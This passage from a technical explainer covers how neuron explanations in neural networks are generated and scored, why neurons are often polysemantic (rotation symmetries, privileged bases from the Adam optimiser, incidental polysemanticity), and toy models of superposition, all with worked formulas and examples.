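Across individual units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Random variation in the human responses would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers also used the score to predict which untested units in two networks would be easiest and hardest. The results of 236 people who took the test on these units matched the predictions well.

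Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models. The average for each model was between 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between models came from a minority of units that scored close to chance. Wider layers tended to score higher. This would be expected if features have to share units when there are too few of them, but wider layers may also differ in other ways.

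The researchers tracked the score of a ResNet-50 during training. It jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for things like colours and later replaces them with more complex ones, which would also explain why more accurate models have lower scores.

Even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because the images that activate its units have similar colours. The score measures whether a unit's extreme images look alike, and they can look alike even if the unit has learned nothing. Random directions in BERT produced convincing patterns in much the same way. The formula also includes similarity to the weakly activating references, so a unit can get credit for what it doesn't respond to, as it could in the test with people.

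### Explain, simulate and score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both the explanation and the test. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain the 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. Many automated pipelines still follow this method, including the one Barez and colleagues use as their standard illustration.

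The procedure has three steps. First, GPT-4 receives texts as a list of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Second, GPT-4 receives the explanation and some texts without the activations, and estimates the activation at every token. This is the simulation. Third, a program computes the correlation between the simulated activations $s_i$ and the actual ones $a_i$:

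$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2\,\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

For example, suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" and the text is "She moved in 2000."

| | She | moved | in | 2000 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The sum in the numerator is 60, and the two sums in the denominator are 48 and 80, so the score is $60/\sqrt{48 \times 80}$, or about 0.97. The simulation missed the weak response to "in", but this barely lowers the score because the neuron's strongest activation dominates the sum.

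OpenAI reported that "the vast majority" of explanations scored poorly, but that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. A later count was about 1,700, or 0.6% of all neurons. The researchers found most of these well-explained neurons uninteresting. The method worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

A neuron with a low score may still have a simple description. The explainer may have missed the pattern, or the simulator may have misapplied a good explanation. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when a more capable model was the explainer. Explanations written by people still scored higher than GPT-4's. But changing the activation function of the model under study also raised the scores, so part of the difficulty came from the neurons themselves.

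Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its pipeline could explain 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

### Errors that a high score can hide

Suppose the neuron in the example responds to "2000" but not to "2001", so half of the explanation is wrong. Its activations on the text "She moved in 2001." are 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0, but the simulation again gives the year a 10. Over the ten tokens of both texts, the correlation is only 0.58. The error is easy to detect, but only if one of the scoring texts contains "2001".

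The texts used for scoring probably won't reveal that the explanation is wrong about "2001". Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that each score came from ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. The neuron doesn't respond to "2001", so selecting texts that activate it doesn't favor ones containing "2001". If 0.1% of all texts contain it, the probability that at least one of the five random texts does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the explanation will almost always keep its high score.

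Huang and colleagues therefore looked for errors directly. They took 300 neurons at random from those whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences, to see whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those phrases fit the explanation. This gives two measures:

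$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{phrases that fit and activate}}{\text{phrases that fit}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{phrases that fit and activate}}{\text{phrases that activate}}$$

Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, meaning that the neurons did not respond to about a third of the phrases the explanations covered, and the explanations did not cover half of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron did not respond to "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping and did respond to part of a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

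The explanations still have some value, since the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.56 to zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. Recall was also a hard test, because any activation above zero counted as a response. A score of 0.8 was meant to show only that an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations, which it can do while missing many weak ones. The same rule made precision easier, because even a faint response to a phrase counted as a success, but the neurons still failed to respond to about a third of the phrases.

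Among the 300 neurons, the F1 score had almost no relationship with GPT-4's original score (a correlation of −0.1). All of these neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, among explanations with scores this high, a higher score is no reason to trust one more than another.

Some explanations are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. More than 30% of those in the dataset contain the words "related to". Another common form is a general concept followed by a specific one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It's unclear whether a neuron with this explanation should also respond to question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, because a program either accepts a phrase or doesn't. Programs would work for spelling patterns and lists of words, but it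 is hard to see how a short one could define "sarcasm".

### Newer describers and fairer samples

In 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trained a language model to describe the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using descriptions that had scored well in simulation. A model trained this way may also learn to make errors that simulation doesn't detect, such as describing a neuron slightly too broadly. The model describes a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which is useful for gated neurons because their two signs can have different meanings.

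One short sentence may not capture a polysemantic neuron, as OpenAI acknowledged, so longer or multiple descriptions suit these neurons better. Mu and Andreas's formulas can join several concepts with OR. Precision and recall help show whether adding a concept improves a description. For the cat-and-car neuron, "cats" alone would probably have good precision but poor recall, because it leaves out the cars. "Animals or vehicles" would have better recall, but poor precision if the neuron ignores horses and boats. "Cats, foxes or cars" should do reasonably well on both.

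Testing a description over a neuron's whole range requires many judgements, because most inputs barely activate the neuron. *Beyond Top Activations* proposes a way to choose which inputs to show to human raters. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), the method is importance sampling, which picks informative inputs more often than they naturally occur and then corrects for this. If $p(x)$ is how often an input occurs and $q(x)$ is how often the sample includes it, then the average of any quantity $f$ over all inputs is approximately

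$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

For example, suppose a neuron is active on one image in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 images would contain about one active image. If the researchers instead draw half their sample from the active images, they can weight each of these by 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, and still estimate the overall average correctly. The paper reports that importance sampling cut the cost of labelling by a factor of about 30.

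A biased sample can also give a bad explanation a high score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts in the data used to evaluate explanations. If texts that activate a neuron differ in some obvious way from those that don't, a scorer could tell them apart without using the explanation. As a safeguard, Huang and colleagues repeated the test with explanations that belong to other neurons. Any score that remains cannot come from the content of the explanation.

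### Descriptions of image units

Network Dissection could only choose labels from its own list of concepts. According to *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), later methods use language models and models such as CLIP to describe units more freely. CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published in 2023, runs the same photographs through CLIP and the network under study. If the photographs that activate a unit are also the ones that CLIP matches most closely with "striped", then "striped" is a good label for the unit. The method needs no hand-labelled pixels, but any mistaken associations in CLIP can end up in the labels. If CLIP is also used to test the labels, the test will miss those mistakes.

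Some newer systems form a hypothesis about a unit and then run experiments to check it. *Letting the neural code speak* applies this approach to neurons in the visual system of monkeys. It uses models that predict each neuron's response, so the system can test a description on new images without another recording session. The result is only as reliable as the model's predictions for those images. For artificial networks, a system can measure the real activation every time.

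It is hard to tell whether a description is correct when nobody knows what the unit does. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a benchmark by Sarah Schwettmann and others that avoids this problem by using artificial functions inspired by the behaviour of network units. The designers know what each function does, so they can check a system's description against it. However, a system might describe these functions well and still fail on real neurons, whose behaviour may be much less tidy.

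### Does changing the neuron have the predicted effect?

A description can predict a neuron's activations perfectly even if the network makes no use of the neuron. Two studies of image classifiers seem to disagree about whether easily understood units matter. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues found that units which responded selectively to one class were no more important to the network than less selective units. Borowski and colleagues cite this work as suggesting that easily understood units may play a smaller role. In 2020, David Bau and colleagues found that removing certain units made a network worse at recognizing particular classes.

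The two findings are compatible because a unit can be essential for one class and barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose a network distinguishes 100 equally common classes, and removing a dog unit lowers only its accuracy on dogs, from 90% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by half a point. If removing a less selective unit lowers accuracy by one point in every class, overall accuracy falls by one point, so that unit looks twice as important. To test the label "dogs", researchers need to measure accuracy on dogs and on the other classes separately.

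A unit can also have a simple description without being selective for a class. The fur unit in InceptionV1 presumably responds to many breeds and species, so it would count as unselective, yet "fur" describes it well. A finding about class-selective units therefore doesn't apply to all units with simple descriptions.

Ablation shows that a network needs a unit for something, but not that the unit carries the information in its label. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions, which replace an activation with its value from another input. Suppose a neuron in GPT-2 XL supposedly represents years. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation, $z$. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron fixed at $z$. If this neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. In general, for a base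 input $b$ and a source input $s$, the prediction is

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

where $M(s)$ is the model's ordinary run on $s$, $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ is its run on $b$ with neuron $a$ fixed at $z$, and $\tau$ reads off the answer. The score is the percentage of input pairs for which the prediction holds.

They tested explanations of about 80,000 neurons, all relating to numbers, verbs, times or places. The tasks included converting units, choosing the tense of a verb and naming the capital of a country. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, and swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. They compared the results with swapping the activations of the same number of random neurons, and with swapping those of the neurons that best tracked the concept in the test inputs.

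On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as editing random ones. Only the neurons chosen for numbers had more effect than random ones, and even they had much less effect than neurons chosen by their activations.

The swaps did work when the researchers chose neurons in other ways. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept had 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The information was therefore fairly concentrated, but the explanations pointed to the wrong neurons. One reason may be that an explanation such as "numbers" can apply both to a neuron that detects a number and to one that helps compare two numbers. A task may depend on only one of them.

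Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron was enough to change the answer. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than the result for groups. After a single swap, every other neuron that carries the year still indicates 2023, so the model may well answer 2024 even if the explanation of the swapped neuron is correct. Arora and colleagues had more success with verbs in Llama, but they changed a whole group of neurons and chose them without relying on descriptions.

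## Why minimising a loss does not tie a concept to a neuron

Training does not directly favour storing a piece of information, such as a year, in a single neuron. The loss depends on the network's outputs, so two networks that give the same output for every input have the same loss, even if their inner neurons behave very differently.

### Rotating a layer without changing the output

Suppose one layer computes $W_1x$ and the next multiplies the result by $W_2$, with no nonlinear function in between. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix. Its transpose $R^\top$ reverses the rotation, so inserting both changes nothing:

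$$W_2W_1x = (W_2R^\top)(RW_1)x$$

The network on the right has different weights and hidden activations but the same outputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using any invertible matrix and its inverse. A rotation also preserves the sum of the squared weights, so even weight decay, a common penalty on that sum, doesn't favour either version.

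For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, each on its own neuron. The first feature has the direction (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). A rotation by 45 degrees,

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix},$$

turns these directions into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features. If the features have values 3 and 1, the activations are 1.41 and 2.83 instead of 3 and 1. The next layer can still recover the first feature exactly, as 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 = 3, and the second as −0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 = 1.

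The two feature directions are still perpendicular, so neither feature interferes with the other. Both neurons are polysemantic even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features rather than by what individual neurons respond to.

Engineers rotate real language models in this way. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotated the residual streams of Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The rotation itself leaves the output unchanged but spreads out unusually large activations, which makes the numbers easier to store with only four bits each.

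### What a nonlinear function changes

The rotation no longer works if a ReLU acts on each neuron between the two layers. Suppose one input has feature values (1, 1) and another has (0, 2). Without the rotation, the ReLU leaves both pairs unchanged, so they stay distinct. After the rotation, the pairs become (0, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). The ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, so both inputs give (0, 1.41), and no later layer can recover the difference.

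Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes remain possible. They looked for every invertible matrix $A$ that has a counterpart $B$ such that

$$\text{ReLU}(Az) = B\,\text{ReLU}(z) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

The only such matrices reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. For instance, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels this. Neither reordering nor rescaling affects which inputs activate a neuron. For the sigmoid, an older nonlinear function that maps every total to a value between 0 and 1, the only such matrices are those that reorder the neurons.

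Godfrey and colleagues transformed the inputs to a ReLU in a small image classifier, froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest. Accuracy dropped much more after a random rotation than after random reordering and rescaling. Bau's team had rotated AlexNet's activations with almost no loss of accuracy, but there the next layer could undo the rotation.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions. The neurons of an MLP layer form one, while the residual stream has none by design.

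If the nonlinear function makes neurons special, then in networks without that function, neurons should be no easier to interpret than other directions. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by repeating the rotation test on a ResNet-50, on a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, and on a ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinear function there. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in the ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the other two networks, and in the ConvNeXt the number rose. Those two networks also had far fewer interpretable units before rotation. This left less room for a drop, but it fits the same explanation.

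Besides reordering and rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network, one can change their number without changing the network's output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) analysed such changes in networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. For example, one can add two neurons with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 3 and −3. Their contributions always cancel, so they can respond to anything without affecting the output. Either neuron might be easy to label, and ablating it would suggest that the network needs it, because the other's contribution would no longer be cancelled.

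Theiss and colleagues found that two networks can compute exactly the same function even when their hidden activations give almost completely different measures of which inputs are similar. Spare neurons make this possible. Under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest norm, a measure of overall size, rules out these differences and weights each feature by its contribution to the output. Weight decay favours small weights, so it should discourage pairs of neurons whose effects cancel, but this doesn't show how many such pairs remain in a large trained model.

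### Special axes in the residual stream

The residual stream should have no special axes, but in trained transformers some of its entries are up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in random directions, a large feature would spread over all the entries. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, by Nelson Elhage and two colleagues at Anthropic, measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. For the $d$ entries $x_i$ at one token, with mean $\bar{x}$, it is

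$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a stream whose features pointed in random directions would also have a kurtosis of about 3. A list of 99 zeros and a single 1 has a kurtosis of about 98. In a model with 200 million parameters, the stream's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers randomly rotated the same activations.

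They then looked for the cause of the large entries. The normalisation step in a standard transformer depends slightly on the choice of axes, but the large entries persisted when they replaced it with one that doesn't. Rounding errors were another possible cause, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. However, rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, which counts against this explanation.

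The most informative experiment was to train a new model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. Each layer rotated what it read from the stream and reversed the rotation when it wrote back. The model performed as well as before. Its stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the large entries reappeared in the rotated values the layers used. The special axes were therefore those in which the layers' weights were stored. When every layer had a different rotation, the effect almost vanished, which suggests that it builds up over many layers that share the same axes.

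This pointed to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's own recent gradients:

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient for weight $i$, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

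Adam's division makes its step depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 1). Gradient descent moves them in the direction (−4, −1). On its first step, Adam divides each number by its absolute value and moves them in the direction (−1, −1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (2.12, 3.54). Gradient descent gives (−2.12, −3.54), which is the same step as before in the new coordinates. Adam again gives (−1, −1), but in the original axes this is (−1.41, 0), a different direction from the step it took before the rotation.

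Elhage and his colleagues singled out Adam by elimination. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested it directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent gradients but does not rescale each weight's update separately. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above that of a bell curve. With gradient descent, it stayed near the bell curve's value throughout training, although reaching the same loss took about 16 times as many steps.

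This is strong evidence that Adam causes the special axes in that model, because the architecture and data were the same. But the result comes from only one small model, and Caples and Neuhaus do not know exactly how Adam's rescaling draws features towards the axes. High kurtosis also shows only that some entries are unusually large, and those entries may not represent anything a person could name.

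Some recent language models use a different optimiser. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 trained them with Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes how Muon rescales each weight matrix as a whole. If $M$ is the matrix of averaged gradients, the step is approximately

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(MM^\top)^{-1/2}M$$

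Replacing $M$ with $RM$ turns this step into $R\,\Delta W$, so Muon, like gradient descent, gives the same result in rotated axes. The axes in the residual streams of models trained with Muon should therefore stand out less, though they may still stand out somewhat, because developers usually still train the embeddings and biases with Adam. There is little evidence so far. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Muon and with Adam on eight benchmarks. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four, Adam gave slightly lower kurtosis on two, and the other two were practically tied. Fine-tuning starts from a model that is already trained, so these results may be weak evidence of how the axes first form.

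### A reason to align, but no guarantee

With a privileged basis, aligning features with neurons can affect the loss, but *Toy Models of Superposition* stresses that features often fail to align anyway. Superposition is one reason. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists several other ways neurons can each respond to a mix of features, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

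Sometimes a mixed neuron is simply the right component for the task. Suppose a network with one layer of ReLU neurons has to multiply two numbers, $x$ and $y$. It can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

and approximate each square with ReLU neurons, which respond to $x+y$ or $x-y$. A network with four neurons trained on this task learned approximately this solution. Someone who changed one input at a time would find neurons that respond to both $x$ and $y$ and might call them polysemantic. One could also argue that $x+y$ and $x-y$ are the features, and that the observer merely started with the wrong ones.

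Training may also stop at a solution that is good but not the best. Suppose two features each occur independently in one input out of 1,000. If sharing a neuron causes errors only when both are present, it affects one input in a million. The gradient that would separate them is then very weak compared with the random variation between training steps. Features that often occur together may also share a neuron because one neuron for the combination can be nearly as useful as two, but this doesn't explain neurons that respond to obviously unrelated things. Noise during training can also encourage a network to spread each feature over several neurons. Bereska and Gavves mention dropout, which has this effect because it switches off random neurons.

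Comparisons between networks also suggest that what a network represents aligns only partly with its neurons. Godfrey and colleagues took two small image classifiers with different random starting weights and connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. When the connection could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy fell by less than ten points at all but one of the layers they tried. When the connection could form any weighted sums of neurons, accuracy hardly fell. Much of what a neuron represents in one network therefore has a counterpart in a single neuron of the other, but some of it corresponds to a combination of several neurons.

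### Mixing by accident

Two features can also end up on one neuron by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. Each neuron's random initial weights make it respond slightly more to some features than to others. Training amplifies these differences, so the neuron that first responded most to a feature tends to end up representing it. If the same neuron happens to respond most to both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both, even while other neurons represent nothing.

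An earlier report on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, studies a small network that has to reproduce its input. There are $n$ features and at least as many neurons, $m$. Each feature $i$ has a list $W_i$ of $m$ weights, one for each neuron. Only one feature is present at a time, and training minimises

$$L = \sum_i \Big[(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\text{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda\|W_i\|_1\Big]$$

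The first term is smallest when each feature's list has length 1, so that the network reproduces the feature at full strength. The middle term penalises features whose directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The last term adds up the absolute values of the weights. Because only one feature is present at a time, this penalises the neurons' activations.

The last term creates the privileged basis here, since this network has no nonlinear function on its inner neurons. In the 45-degree example, the absolute values add up to 1 for the direction (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.71, 0.71). Unlike weight decay, this penalty therefore favours placing each feature on a single neuron.

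The competition between neurons follows from the way each weight changes. If we ignore the middle term and a constant factor, the size of the weight $W_{ik}$ between feature $i$ and neuron $k$ changes at the rate

$$(1-\|W_i\|^2)\,|W_{ik}| - \lambda$$

The upward push is proportional to the weight, while the downward push is the same for all weights. Suppose $\|W_i\|^2$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.01. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02, and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at 0.005. The threshold between growing and shrinking rises as training continues, until only one weight is left.

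If two features have their largest weights on the same neuron and those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes one or both of them off the neuron. If the signs differ, the neuron activates positively for one feature and negatively for the other. The ReLU at the output then prevents interference, so moving the features to separate neurons would not reduce the loss.

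We can estimate how often this happens by assigning every feature to a random neuron, independently of the others. Any two features share a neuron with probability $1/m$, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that share one is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

If each of 100 features were assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron would be 4,950/100 = 49.5. These pairs would lie on only about 26 neurons, because three features on one neuron count as three pairs. With 10,000 neurons, the expected number of pairs would be 0.495, but there would still be a 39% chance that at least one pair shares a neuron.

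About half of the colliding pairs should have opposite signs and survive training, so Lecomte and colleagues predict roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons.

| Features | Neurons | Expected pairs on the same neuron | Predicted polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 256 | 256 | 127.5 | 64 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 8 | 4 |

They trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to $1/m$, as predicted, and the predicted factor of 1/4 was also fairly accurate. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient remedy. With a million features, it would take about 500 billion neurons to reduce the expected number of colliding pairs to one.

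The experiment shows that polysemanticity can arise without a shortage of neurons, but its conditions favour accidental mixing. Two features with opposite signs on one neuron cancel when both are present at equal strength, and the network then reproduces neither. This never happened in training because the features appeared one at a time. A reader of the report predicted that mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred together often enough. The researchers agreed that this matters but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in real data.

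Few modern networks use a penalty on activations, but the 2024 paper found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity. In other toy networks, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that starting with negative biases led to about as many monosemantic neurons as the best penalty on activations, with a lower loss. The starting values can therefore affect how mixed the neurons become, even when the loss function stays the same.

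Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in large models is accidental. To separate two features that share a neuron by accident, Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing training. The copies might then diverge until each represents one feature. If the network has more features than neurons, splitting one neuron this way would leave most of the others representing as many features as before.

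## Superposition: storing more features than there are neurons

A layer that represents more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, layers in trained networks often do this by storing features along overlapping directions. Neurons would then respond to several features because having features share neurons lowers the loss.

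A layer with $m$ neurons has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up part of another, which is called interference. Interference can be tolerable because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in the space grows exponentially with $m$ for a fixed small overlap. Many features are also sparse, meaning they are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features are rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues describe a network in superposition as a noisy simulation of a larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

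### Two features in one number

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Two features are each present independently with probability $p$, and each equals 1 when present and 0 when absent. The network stores only their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and reads them back as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

If only the first feature is present, $h$ is 1 and the readouts are correctly 1 and 0. If only the second is present, $h$ is −1 and the readouts are correctly 0 and 1. The code fails only when both are present, because $h$ is then 0 and both readouts are 0. This happens with probability $p^2$ and causes a squared error of 1 for each feature, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature exactly and always reading the other as zero would instead give an expected error of $p$.

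For $p = 0.1$, sharing gives an error of 0.02 and dropping a feature gives 0.1. Sharing has the lower error when $p < 1/2$, and at $p = 1/2$ both errors are 0.5. If the network always outputs the average value $p$ for the dropped feature instead of zero, the error from dropping falls to $p(1-p)$, and sharing is better only when $p < 1/3$.

Sharing helps here only because of the ReLU. Without it, the best linear readout recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. This leaves a total error of $p(1-p)$, the same as storing one feature and guessing the average of the other.

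### Three features in two dimensions

Two dimensions can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the layer's activations with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readouts for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
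| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neuron 1 responds positively to A and negatively to B and C. Neuron 2 does not respond to A, but responds to B and C with opposite signs. Neither neuron represents a single feature, yet the readouts are perfect when only one feature is present. When two are present, each seems half as strong as it is. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel and leave the layer in the same state as when none is present, so no readout can recover them.

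### Does training find such arrangements?

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature $x_i$ was absent with probability $S$ and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network computed

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

where column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of feature $i$. The loss weighted each feature's error by an importance $I_i$, which represents how much the feature would help a real network's predictions:

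$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

How the network stored five features in two dimensions depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, as in the difference code, and dropped the least important one. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

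Without the final ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. For that linear version, the loss is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first term falls when the network stores another feature, and the second rises when directions overlap. In a linear network, overlap always raises the second term by more than the extra feature lowers the first. A ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference when only one feature is present, so that interference adds nothing to the second term. A slightly negative bias can also remove small amounts of positive interference.

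To separate the effects of sparsity and importance, the team trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and varied how often each feature was present from always to 1% of the time. The network either dropped the second feature, gave it the only dimension, or stored it opposite the first. The two features shared the dimension only when they were sparse, and the boundaries between the three outcomes looked sharp.

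Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher who replicated these experiments, calculated the loss exactly for networks without a bias. In a comment published with the paper, he reports that the best weights sometimes change gradually instead of abruptly. He also found another arrangement, in which two important features that are often present have almost the same direction, so the network cannot separate them.

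Features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions if there was room, while features that never occurred together got opposite ones. Olah and colleagues similarly suggested that InceptionV1 can mix cars and dogs because they rarely appear in the same place. The parallel is loose because a ReLU neuron cannot signal one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones.

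### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the dimensions of a layer as a budget. The capacity of a feature is the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes the feature itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others therefore has a capacity of 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three features at 120 degrees, each capacity is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. A dropped feature has a capacity of 0. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions, and the three features at 120 degrees reach this limit, with a total of 2 in two dimensions.

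At the lowest loss, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount whichever feature that shares a dimension receives it. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if, until it has one, each small increase in its capacity reduces the loss by more than this shared amount. The network drops a feature if even the first small increase would reduce the loss by less.

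Sharing therefore requires diminishing returns. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs and whose task is to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. A feature shares dimensions if

$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v_i < \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ depends on how many dimensions are available and $k$ is the features' kurtosis, which is higher for rarer features. More important features get their own dimension, and the network drops less important ones. If $k$ is 3 or less, the range is empty and no features share. For a feature that is present with probability $p$ and then has a random value from a symmetric range around zero, $k$ is $1.8/p$, so sharing requires $p$ to be below 0.6. At $p = 0.1$, $k$ is 18, and features share if their importance lies between about $0.12\lambda$ and $\lambda$.

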